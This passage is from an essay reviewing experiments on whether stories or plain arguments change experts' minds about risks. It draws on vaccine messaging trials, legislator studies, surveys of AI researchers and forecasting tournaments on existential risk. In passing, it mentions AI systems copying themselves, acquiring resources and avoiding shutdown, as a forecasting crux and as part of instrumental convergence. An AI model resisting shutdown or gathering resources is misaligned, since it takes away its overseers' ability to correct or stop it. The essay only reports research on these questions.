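That gap is large, but it amounts to only about five students, because about a quarter of the students, or perhaps 16 in each group, placed themselves right of centre. When Nyhan and Reifler ran a second version of the Iraq experiment in 2006, they found some evidence that sympathetic readers had become more willing to give up the belief. They thought this was because the belief had been widely discredited by then.

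Larger experiments mostly failed to find the effect. Poynter (2016) reported early results from Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, who had shown 8,100 people corrections on 36 topics. Only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and a simpler wording of it did not. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017; journal version 2019) extended this to more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, and concluded that none of the corrections could trigger backfire. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly moved liberals towards the facts on 85% of issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%.

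Some earlier results may have come from poor measurement. Single questions give noisy answers, and *Correcting vaccine misinformation* notes that researchers have linked them to findings of backfire. Its experiment used several questions for each outcome and tested people before the correction, right after it and a week later. The experiment did not reproduce an earlier finding that vaccine corrections backfire, either by making myths more familiar or by frightening people. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* points out that participants may also guess what a study is about and adjust their answers.

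*Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) found no evidence across experiments that telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change backfires. According to a summary of *Communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, the message worked best on people who were doubtful or dismissive, perhaps because their views had the most room to change. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of them changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, with little difference between parties.

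Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, asked Americans how news articles about climate change would affect sceptics. Sceptics predicted that the articles would backfire by about half a standard deviation, leaving readers less convinced that climate change was serious. Climate advocates predicted almost no change. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,000 sceptics to read either one of 60 such articles or an unrelated one. Those who read about climate change became more convinced that it was serious, by 0.23 standard deviations.

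The articles had less effect on strong sceptics than on weak ones, and on average they did not change sceptics' policy support, intentions or donations. Still, sceptics underestimated how open to persuasion even people who shared their views were. Campaigners or engineers who believe that engineers cannot be persuaded could be making the same mistake.

### A story that made a vaccine seem riskier

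The best-known case of a story backfiring comes from a trial on the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, which Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues published in 2014 as *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*. They randomly assigned 1,759 American parents to one of five texts or sets of pictures:

- a correction explaining that evidence does not support a link between the vaccine and autism
- a plain description of the symptoms and dangers of the three diseases
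- a mother's account of her baby son's time in hospital with measles
- pictures of children with the diseases
- a text about feeding birds, as a control

The table gives odds ratios relative to the control group. A ratio above 1 means parents were more likely to give a higher answer, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Message | Some vaccines cause autism | MMR is likely to have serious side effects | Would give MMR to a future child |
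|---|---|---|---|
| Autism correction | 0.55* | 0.81 | 0.52* |
| Description of the diseases | 1.15 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Mother's story | 1.35 | 1.92* | 1.09 |
| Pictures of sick children | 1.47* | 1.18 | 1.29 |

The story increased parents' belief that the vaccine was likely to cause serious side effects. Among parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, the predicted share who thought this "very likely" rose from 7.7% to 13.8%. With eight tests of beliefs in the table, one or two might be significant by chance. After a correction for this, the result for the story remains significant, but the result for the pictures does not.

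The story may have convinced parents that measles was more dangerous than they had thought, though the researchers did not ask them about this. But it raised a related fear, perhaps because a frightening account of a sick child made parents more alert to any harm to children. Similarly, a vivid story about an engineered virus might make readers more afraid of the laboratories that develop vaccines against it.

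The usual explanation of backfire doesn't fit well here. If parents were defending their opposition to vaccines, the story should have affected hostile parents most, but the researchers found no significant difference in its effect on hostile and favourable parents. They suggest that the story may not have been subtle enough to overcome prior beliefs. That might explain why a story would fail to persuade, but it is less clear why the story would make favourable parents more worried about side effects.

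The plain description of the diseases had no such effect, and the difference between it and the story was too large to attribute to chance. This favours plain text, although the two differed in content as well as form. But plain text did not always do better. The autism correction reduced the belief it targeted, so it would have looked successful if only beliefs had been measured. Yet among parents with the least favourable attitudes, the share who said they would be very likely to vaccinate a future child fell from 70% to 45%.

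Intentions barely changed among parents with favourable attitudes, probably because nearly all of them already planned to vaccinate.

The effect of the 2014 story may not be typical. It was measured with a single question about side effects, and Kuru and colleagues' news item about families affected by measles left the perceived risk of vaccines almost unchanged. The 2014 result is still a reason to test a frightening story before using it, and to ask about related beliefs as well as the one the story is meant to change.

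### Whether stories lower sceptics' guard

Many people who deal with sceptics believe that stories work. Vandeberg and colleagues cite a survey in which healthcare providers said they could best convince vaccine-sceptical parents by describing what they had chosen for their own children. These providers have experience with such parents, but the climate study shows how badly people can misjudge what will persuade a sceptic. A doctor's own choice is also evidence of what a well-informed person thinks is safe, so it could persuade parents even if it weren't told as a story.

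The experiments provide little evidence that stories generally overcome resistance. Vandeberg and colleagues found an early sign that they do, but their follow-up experiment did not confirm it. The news articles that changed climate sceptics' views included statistics, moral arguments and personal stories, so their average effect doesn't show which kind worked best.

How people perceive the speaker's purpose could matter more than the format. Koch and Zerback found that repetition tends to make a message more credible to people, but too much makes them see it as an attempt to persuade them. They then react against it and trust the source much less.

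Irritation does not always change beliefs, however. In *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, Skurka and Keating (2024) showed people advertisements against distracted driving over nearly two weeks. The advertisements provoked more resistance than control messages did, and people grew angrier with each exposure, but their attitudes did not change in either direction. An annoyed audience may still be less willing to listen next time.

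Readers can see an argument's purpose from the first line. A writer may lose more trust with a story whose purpose emerges halfway through, especially among specialists who often receive warnings from campaigners. If the story of Ines Carver's foggy morning comes with a note saying who wrote it, why, and which details are invented, an engineer may be less absorbed in it, but she is also less likely to feel tricked.

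## Trials with doctors, legislators and AI researchers

Only a few researchers have randomly assigned professionals to read either a story or something plainer. In the trials with doctors, stories were easier to remember and drew more clicks, but the researchers did not ask what the doctors believed. In the one trial that compared a story with a plain argument and measured beliefs, American state legislators responded worse to the story than to the argument.

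### What doctors remember and click on

*Historias Basadas en la Evidencia para Mejorar el Recuerdo de las Guías* (Kilaru, Perrone and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment with emergency physicians at a regional conference. Some read a summary of an American College of Emergency Physicians guideline on prescribing opioids. Others read an invented story that matched the summary in content and length. According to Penn Medicine, the story is about a doctor treating Frank, a friendly middle-aged man with back pain. She can't get into her state's database of earlier prescriptions, so she follows the guideline and gives him a low dose for a short time. She later learns that he has been collecting Percocet, an opioid painkiller, from several other emergency departments.

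An hour after reading, the doctors wrote down everything they could remember. Of the 95 who started, 82 finished. Story readers recalled 3.1 of the guideline's six themes on average, and summary readers recalled 2.0 (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.6 to 1.7). Story readers recalled three of the themes better and one worse, with no clear difference for the other two.

The researchers also found false or extraneous material in 54% of the summary readers' answers, compared with 21% of the story readers'. Extraneous material could include true facts the doctors already knew, so the summary did not necessarily leave them misinformed.

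Stories can therefore help professionals remember information about their own work, as they helped the online participants in Graeber and colleagues' experiments. Zachary Meisel, the senior researcher, said he had not known what to expect, because medical schools teach doctors to be wary of anecdotes. But the researchers waited only an hour, and they measured only recall, not whether the doctors agreed with the guideline.

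Remembering a message may not change what doctors do, either. *Communicating Guideline Recommendations Using Graphic Narrative Versus Text-Based Broadcast Screensavers* describes a hospital that used screensavers to discourage unnecessary prescriptions of drugs that reduce stomach acid. Of the 43 junior doctors who remembered seeing a screensaver with a story in pictures, 30 could recall its main topic, compared with one of the 54 who remembered a text version. The pictures may have mattered more than the story, and the paper does not describe the comparison as randomised. Of the 70 doctors surveyed, 38 said they were prescribing fewer of these drugs than a year earlier, but only three of those 38 gave the screensavers any credit. The fall in inappropriate prescriptions also seems to have begun before the screensavers appeared.

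*A Randomized Trial Testing the Effect of Narrative Vignettes Versus Guideline Summaries* (Meisel, Metlay and colleagues, 2016) tested whether stories attract doctors' attention. Over nine weeks, 21,226 members of the College received one of two versions of its email newsletter. One included the opening of a story based on interviews with emergency physicians, and the other the opening of a plain description of the opioid guideline. Both linked to the rest of the text, the full guideline and a website that helped doctors enrol in their state's prescription database.

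Doctors were equally likely to open either newsletter, but 4.8% of the story group visited at least one of the linked pages, compared with 1.6% of the other group. Most doctors ignored the message, which participants in the pooled experiments could not do.

A click to finish the story counted as much as a click on the guideline itself, so some of those doctors may just have wanted to know what happened next. In one story, Dr Edelman enters a dark room where a patient refuses to sit up and mumbles that he needs something for his back, and then the text breaks off. The plain version breaks off just before listing the guideline's recommendations, which creates much less suspense.

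Meisel and colleagues calculate that the difference amounts to 680 more doctors engaging with the guideline, but that number includes doctors who only finished the story. They could not tell whether either group was more likely to change its prescribing.

### How officials rate stories

Legislators and other officials are professional decision-makers, but they are often not specialists in the subject of a message. Brownson, Dodson and colleagues (2011), in *Communicating Evidence-Based Information on Cancer Prevention to State-Level Policy Makers*, gave a short policy brief on breast cancer screening to 291 legislators, legislative staff and administrators in six US states. Each brief focused on either data or a story, and included either state or local figures.

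All three groups found the briefs understandable and credible, with average ratings between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5. Legislators found the data-focused brief with state figures most useful, while their staff preferred the story-focused brief with state figures. With three groups and four briefs, each average came from only about 24 people, so a repeat of the trial might well rank the briefs differently. The researchers did not measure whether anyone's beliefs about screening had changed.

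A newer trial with local officials was less favourable to stories. Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024), in *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, showed 331 mayors, councillors and other elected officials one of four briefs each on how zoning rules could help reduce obesity. The usual brief gave the facts in plain language. The story brief described two people in similar situations, one in an area zoned for single-family homes and the other in a mixed-use area. A third brief presented the risks with simple numbers and graphics, and a fourth combined these with stories. The table shows the percentage of officials who agreed with each statement.

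| Statement | Usual brief | Risk graphics | Story | Story and risk graphics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It gives governments a strong reason to act | 58.5 | 51.9 | 31.7 | 42.2 |
| It is believable | 80.5 | 76.5 | 74.4 | 74.7 |
| It affected me emotionally | 25.6 | 28.4 | 38.8 | 36.1 |
| I am likely to use it | 42.7 | 46.9 | 36.6 | 40.2 |

Dodson and colleagues conclude that no format was dominant. That is fair for how likely officials were to use the briefs, but the 27-point gap between the usual brief and the story on the first question is large, and would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the seven ratings compared. The differences in the other rows, including the story's emotional effect, could easily be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless cite that effect as a reason to use stories when raising awareness of a new issue.

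These officials seem to have treated the brief as an argument and judged the story a weak one. But they rated the brief, not their own beliefs, so an official already convinced that zoning affects obesity could still have said the story gave a poor reason to believe it. Fewer than 5% of the officials invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in evidence.

In an earlier survey that Dodson and colleagues cite, policymakers said they read in detail only 27% of the material they receive and never read 35% of it. The doctors' newsletter suggests that stories may get more material read, but numbers can also attract attention. Jonathan Purtle's team found that including local economic evidence made state legislators more likely to engage with material on a health issue, but only if they were Democrats.

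### What legislators think and believe after a story

In *How Narrative Focus and a Statistical Map Shape Health Policy Support*, Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015) recruited 496 state legislators to study how they respond to stories about "food deserts", which are poor areas without a supermarket nearby. Some read about Jason Footes, a real boy in Philadelphia who was trying to lose weight in a neighbourhood with little healthy food. Others read a similar account of the city's children in general. Within each group, some also saw a map of food deserts across the United States. A control group read nothing.

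Legislators who read a text then wrote down up to three thoughts about it. Those who read about Jason without seeing the map raised an average of 0.46 objections each, about twice as many as the other groups (0.19 to 0.22). One wrote, "I doubt the location of a supermarket is going to fix Jason's problem."

The researchers had expected this, because a legislator may doubt that one boy is typical, and a map shows that the problem is widespread. So a story about one person can provoke more objections than the same story plus a statistic. No group read a plain argument for comparison.

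None of the messages significantly increased support for the three policies they promoted. Support for grants to shops that sell healthy food, for example, averaged 3.10 out of 5 after Jason's story alone, 3.35 after his story with the map and 3.24 in the control group. The researchers measured attitudes and did not directly ask whether legislators believed that food deserts cause obesity.

Jeff Niederdeppe also worked on the later trial that did measure beliefs. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, gave 623 state legislators one of the following in late 2019:

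- a 521-word argument for state spending on childcare
- a 671-word story making the same case through Alisha and Jason, a couple in Denver who struggle to find affordable care for their two children
- the argument and a shortened version of the story
- no message

The legislators then rated their support for the policies and how likely they were to promote them, for instance by discussing them with colleagues. They also rated four beliefs in favour of the policies (for example, that good childcare is a sound investment for society) and three against (for example, that state spending on it is wasteful). The table shows differences in points on scales from 1 to 7, with asterisks marking those that are statistically significant.

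| Outcome | Story compared with no message | Story compared with argument | Both texts compared with argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the policies | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Intention to promote them | −0.36* | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Beliefs in favour | −0.30 | −0.37* | −0.18 |
| Beliefs against | +0.42* | +0.49* | +0.30 |

Legislators who read the story ended up with less favourable beliefs about childcare spending than those who read the argument (*d* of about 0.26 for beliefs in favour and 0.30 for beliefs against). The story seems to have backfired, since its readers did worse than the control group on every outcome, although not always significantly.

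The argument wasn't persuasive either. It changed each set of beliefs by only about 0.07 points compared with no message (the first column minus the second). It did better than the story because it left legislators' beliefs roughly unchanged.

There are several reasons not to put too much weight on the apparent backfire:

- The researchers asked about policy support before anyone read a message, but their main comparisons seem to use only the answers given afterwards. If the story group happened to include more opponents of childcare spending from the start, the story would look harmful even if it had no effect.
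- They excluded legislators who spent less than 20 seconds on a message. They could not do the same in the control group, which had no message to read, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. This matters less when comparing the story with the argument.
- They had not registered their predictions about beliefs in advance. After a strict correction for the four outcomes, only the story's disadvantage on beliefs against the policies would remain significant when compared with the argument, and only just.

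Still, nothing in these results suggests that telling legislators a story works better than giving them the reasons.

The same texts affected the public differently. In a separate experiment that autumn, the story increased people's support for childcare policies, and it worked better than the argument among those initially least likely to support them. Experiments on the public can therefore be a poor guide to how professionals will respond, even to identical texts.

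Winett and colleagues suggest that legislators were harder to persuade because most had already dealt with childcare policy and had their own voting records in mind. Legislators also use stories to promote their own policies, which could make them suspicious of other people's stories. Specialist knowledge seems a less likely explanation, because legislators on health or education committees (about a third of the sample for each) did not respond differently from their colleagues.

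Political loyalty may have been more important, because the story reduced beliefs in favour of the policies more among Republicans than among Democrats. Engineers have no party line on transformer failures, so a story about such a failure might not provoke the same reaction. The beliefs in this trial were also partly value judgements, such as whether childcare is a "sound investment", unlike estimates of how likely a satellite attack is.

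### A survey of AI researchers

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, covered beliefs closer to technological risk. Field recruited 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics. They rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a five-point scale, then read one of four passages and rated the statements again. Only 87 got past the reading stage.

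The passages were:

- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarises why AI might be hard to align with human goals
- part of Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which warns mainly about other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose for its vivid and emotional scenario of the near future
- a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which did not mention existential risk and served as a baseline

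Concern about catastrophic risks rose slightly after the readings, but neither the rise nor the differences between passages were statistically significant. Readers found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing. When asked what was wrong with their reading, one respondent complained that it had no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events," which suggests that this expert disliked being told a story. Others objected to the reasoning, including two who complained about extrapolation from past trends, which a plain argument could also use.

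Field takes the similar responses to such different texts as support for the idea that AI experts have robust worldviews. That may be true, but the survey was too small to show it. Its 87 participants were divided among four passages, so each passage had about 22 readers. If one passage changed beliefs by 0.2 standard deviations more than another, about as large as the average advantages in the pooled experiments, a comparison of two groups of 22 would detect the difference only about 10% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 400 readers per passage.

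Comparing each person's answers before and after reading removes much of the variation between people. But even if the two sets of answers had a correlation of .8, the survey would detect the difference only about 20% of the time. It could reliably detect only differences of around 0.6 points or more on the five-point scale. A text that changed experts' beliefs that much in five minutes would be remarkable, and few texts in the experiments on the public had nearly as large an effect.

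A larger sample would still not have isolated the effect of telling a story, because the passages differed in author, subject and date as well as form. Russell's passage may have seemed convincing because he is a famous AI researcher, because it was about AI and Joy's mostly was not, or because his reasons were better.

Many of the experts were not familiar with the usual arguments, so prior exposure is unlikely to explain the weak effects. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Experts who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated (*r* = −.23).

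Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. However, people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, which would produce the same correlation. In the survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about, but recent progress has probably made that opinion less common.

### What AI researchers want to read

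Field also describes structured interviews that Vael Gates conducted with about 100 AI researchers in early 2022. Gates found that machine learning researchers preferred material written for them by other machine learning researchers, which tends to be more technical and less philosophical. This is a useful hint for choosing a first text to send to a specialist, but people may not be persuaded by the kind of text they prefer. In Mäki and colleagues' vaccine trials, people who said they preferred anecdotes were not persuaded by them. AI researchers may also trust a colleague's technical paper more because of who wrote it, whatever its style.

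The interviews consisted mainly of argument. Gates spent 40 to 60 minutes with each researcher, presenting reasons to worry about advanced AI and discussing the researcher's objections. When Gates emailed them five or six months later, about half of those who replied said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work.

These numbers are encouraging for plain argument in conversation, but there was no comparison group, and the researchers may have wanted to be polite. The question also didn't ask which way their beliefs had changed, so a researcher who found the arguments weaker than expected could truthfully have answered yes.

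### Experts who changed their minds about data

Experts can be willing to change their minds. In 2021, Alex McDiarmid and colleagues reported on psychologists' beliefs about well-known findings in their field before and after four large projects tried to replicate those findings. After seeing the results, the psychologists revised their beliefs by about as much as they had predicted, though by less than the researchers' model implied they should have if they trusted the new results. They did not become more critical of a replication when it contradicted their beliefs, and having a personal stake in a finding did not seem to prevent them from changing their minds.

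Officials can also respond to plain research findings. In the same year, Jonas Hjort and colleagues reported two experiments with Brazilian mayors and other municipal officials. In the first, officials changed their beliefs about a policy's effects when they learned what studies had found, and they placed more value on studies with larger samples. In the second, the researchers told mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, which made the mayors' towns 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

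These results show that professionals can change their beliefs without a story when the evidence is strong and bears directly on the question. They don't show that data works better than a story, because neither team compared the two. The topics were also favourable to persuasion by data. A replication gives psychologists a new measurement of exactly the effect they were asked about, and few mayors have strong feelings about reminder letters. Someone warning of a danger that has never occurred has no comparable measurement to offer.

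AI researchers may have evidence about the technology itself. Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts asks them in surveys when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2022, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, that date had moved up to 2047. The surveys did not follow the same group of people, so some of the change could reflect who answered. The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% both times. Rapid progress may have convinced many of them that powerful AI was closer without convincing the typical researcher that it was more dangerous.

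## Scenarios and debates among forecasters

AI researchers who answer a survey give their estimates in a few minutes and don't have to defend them. Some other studies have asked experts to judge or imagine detailed scenarios, or to argue for weeks or months with people who disagree. The scenarios raised the probabilities that experts gave, sometimes to totals that make no sense, while the arguments hardly changed them. But the two kinds of study differ in almost everything else, so they don't show that stories persuade experts better than reasons do.

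### When a story seems likelier than one of its parts

The probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one, because whenever both happen, each one happens. People who judge otherwise commit the *conjunction fallacy*. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, people read about Linda, whose personality fits the stereotype of a feminist but not that of a bank teller. Many judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

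In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman reported that professional forecasters make the same kind of error about world events. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability that an event would happen in 1983, while others estimated the probability of both the event and a possible cause. Students in Canada answered similar questions. The table shows geometric means, which keep a few high guesses from dominating the average.

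| Who answered | Event | Event alone | Event with a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations (cause: the Soviet Union invades Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% (cause: oil prices rise dramatically) | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people (cause: an earthquake in California) | 2.2% | 3.1% |

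One group of forecasters rated an invasion followed by a diplomatic break more than three times as likely as another group rated a break for any reason. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one version, so nobody could have taken "suspend relations" to mean "suspend relations without an invasion".

Because of the same design, no individual forecaster contradicted themselves, and the results don't show which group was further from the truth. The people who read about Poland may have given too high a figure because the plot was plausible. Or the others may have given too low a figure because they failed to think of Poland, in which case the story gave its readers useful information. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of judging probability.

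Changing the question can reduce the error. In one version of a health survey problem, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the researchers asked how many out of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made this mistake, and only 11% did if they first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Some psychologists argue that people often take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", which would explain part of this improvement. That explains the forecasters' answers less convincingly, since they chose from a list of percentages.

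### Multiplying steps and adding routes

Suppose a scenario about satellites has five steps. Two powers enter a crisis, one of them attacks the other's navigation satellites, the attack disables more satellites than the operators can quickly replace, the backups at ports and telephone exchanges fail, and the disruption lasts more than a month. If each step has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole story is:

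0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

Each uncertain detail that writers add to make a story more convincing also makes it less probable. A reader could find every step more likely than not and still be wrong to expect the whole story to come true. A sixth step of the same kind would lower the probability to about 12%.

The usual reply is that a disaster can happen in many ways. Navigation signals could also fail because of a solar storm, a software fault or widespread jamming. If six independent causes each had a 17% chance of producing a long outage, the chance of at least one such outage would be about 67%. A low probability for one story therefore doesn't limit the total risk. Someone who finds the plot of a published scenario such as *AI 2027* unlikely has not shown that the danger it describes is unlikely.

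The routes may not be independent, though. If all six begin with the same crisis, which has a 70% chance of happening, their total probability can't exceed 70%. Multiplication can also give too low an answer, because someone estimating the fourth step may forget to assume that the first three have happened. If the right figure for each step is 90%, the whole five-step story has a probability of 59%.

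Tversky and Kahneman suggested that scenarios make an outcome that needs a chain of likely steps seem more likely than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. So an engineer who pictures satellite failure as one vivid story could overestimate the chance of that story and still underestimate the overall chance of losing the satellite signals.

The same arithmetic applies to plain arguments. A case for worry that needs five premises, each 70% likely given the ones before it, is also only 17% likely to be sound. But an argument's premises are usually explicit, so they are easier to count than the steps of a plot.

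### Political experts who imagined too much

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenarios on political experts while researching his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins summarises the main project, which ran for almost 20 years, in *Expert Political judgment*. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, yet their forecasts barely beat giving each of three possible outcomes a 33% chance, and they did no better in their own speciality than outside it.

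Better forecasters differed from worse ones in their style of thinking. Tetlock called those who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs", and those who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories "foxes". When events surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by only 19%.

One might therefore expect foxes to make the best use of scenarios. Companies hire consultants to lead exercises in which managers imagine several futures in detail, on the theory that this makes them less overconfident. Tetlock asked his experts to do something similar for the possible break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Econlib describes what happened:

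- Before the exercise, the probabilities that experts gave to all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%.
- The experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, so their forecasts became less accurate.
- Foxes who specialised in the country at issue made the largest errors. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss strange possibilities, and this protected them.

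Probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens to Canada, because only one of the outcomes can occur. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence. Canada stayed together, but that doesn't show that a 20% chance of breakup was too high, since events with a 20% chance usually don't happen. Tetlock also used only two topics.

If the exercise inflated every probability equally, an expert who had given Canada's break-up a 20% chance would now give it about 32%, and would also think the other outcomes were more likely. Someone who asked only about the break-up would miss the other increases, and might conclude that a vivid scenario had taught the expert to take the risk seriously.

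These results also count against the idea that specialist knowledge protects people from stories. Specialists can supply causes and details that outsiders wouldn't think of, which makes the imagined future more convincing. However, Tetlock's experts imagined the scenarios themselves, and they may have been less critical of their own than they would be of a campaigner's.

Tetlock and Lebow's *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001) reports a similar pattern in how experts judge the past. Experts who were strongly committed to a theory and liked definite answers were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly turned out differently. Such experts may be the hardest to persuade with a scenario about a rare disaster. The experts most easily persuaded by scenarios are also the most likely to give them too much weight. Neither set of exercises included a group that considered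 a plain list of reasons, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from storytelling and how much from thinking about each possibility in turn.

### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest attempt to find out whether forecasters can change each other's minds about such disasters by arguing. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran it from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were *superforecasters*, generalists who had made accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The other 80 were experts, including 32 in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in climate and 15 in long-term risks generally. (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives the two totals the other way round, but the breakdown by field adds up to 80 experts.)

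*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts on their own, then discussed the questions online, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined teams debated again and submitted new forecasts. Finally, participants could see another team's reasoning and revise their forecasts once more.

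Accurate forecasts of extinction are hard to reward because no forecaster would survive to receive the prize. The organisers instead paid people for accurate short-term forecasts, for explanations that persuaded others, and for correctly guessing other participants' long-term forecasts.

Despite these incentives, neither the superforecasters nor the experts materially changed the other group's views, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The gap was especially wide on AI. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at about 3%. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

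### Eight weeks on a single disagreement

One possible explanation is that the participants in 2022 spent too little time on AI, because they had 59 questions to discuss. In April and May 2023, the institute therefore brought together 22 people to discuss only AI risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

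The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts. The researchers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material and discussed it in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

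Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the researchers defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Under Bayes' rule, a sceptic should move from 0.10% to 0.12% after seeing evidence that is 1.2 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. To move from 0.10% to 20%, the sceptic would need evidence about 250 times as likely. Very few arguments, even good ones, are that strong.

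The concerned group's change looks more substantial, but in a group of 11, one or two people near the middle changing their estimates could produce it. Arguments also don't fully explain the change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The study had no comparison group that updated its forecasts without discussion.

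Rosenberg and colleagues tested four hypotheses about why the two sides disagreed.

| Hypothesis | What they found |
|---|---|
| The groups hadn't engaged with or understood each other's arguments | Moderate evidence against this. Participants put in 25 to 100 hours each and could summarise the other side's case well |
| They expected different things to happen by 2030 | This explained little of the gap |
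| They expected different things in the long term | This mattered, but they disagreed less about the next thousand years than about this century |
| They had different worldviews | The disagreement about AI often led back to more basic ones |

To test the second hypothesis, the participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would reduce the expected gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

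That is only 5% of the gap, but a rational person can't expect any single answer to change their estimate much in a known direction. For example, someone who puts the risk at 25% might see a 20% chance of good news that would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance of no such news, which would raise it to 29.7%. The probability-weighted average is still 25%. If both sides could already see that some likely discovery would bring them together, they would have moved closer before it happened.

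On the third hypothesis, both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the death of half the population or very low well-being.

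The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the idea that when a more intelligent species arrives, as humans did on most continents, less intelligent ones often die out. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments helped with forecasting and wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

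### Why they did not converge

In theory, two honest, rational people who start from the same assumptions should not keep disagreeing once they know each other's estimates. Karger and colleagues say the lack of movement in participants' estimates would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence as Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, the researchers report that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

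This evidence fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a person could sincerely think that AI will be harmless in 2030 and deadly in 2070. It also bears more on the people who feared AI than on the superforecasters, who were just as hard to persuade.

About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. For the 2023 project, the researchers deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly, and who are probably harder to persuade than a typical grid engineer or AI researcher who has never taken a side. Selection can explain much of the gap between the groups and some of their stubbornness, but many of the tournament's superforecasters had no obvious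 attachment to either view.

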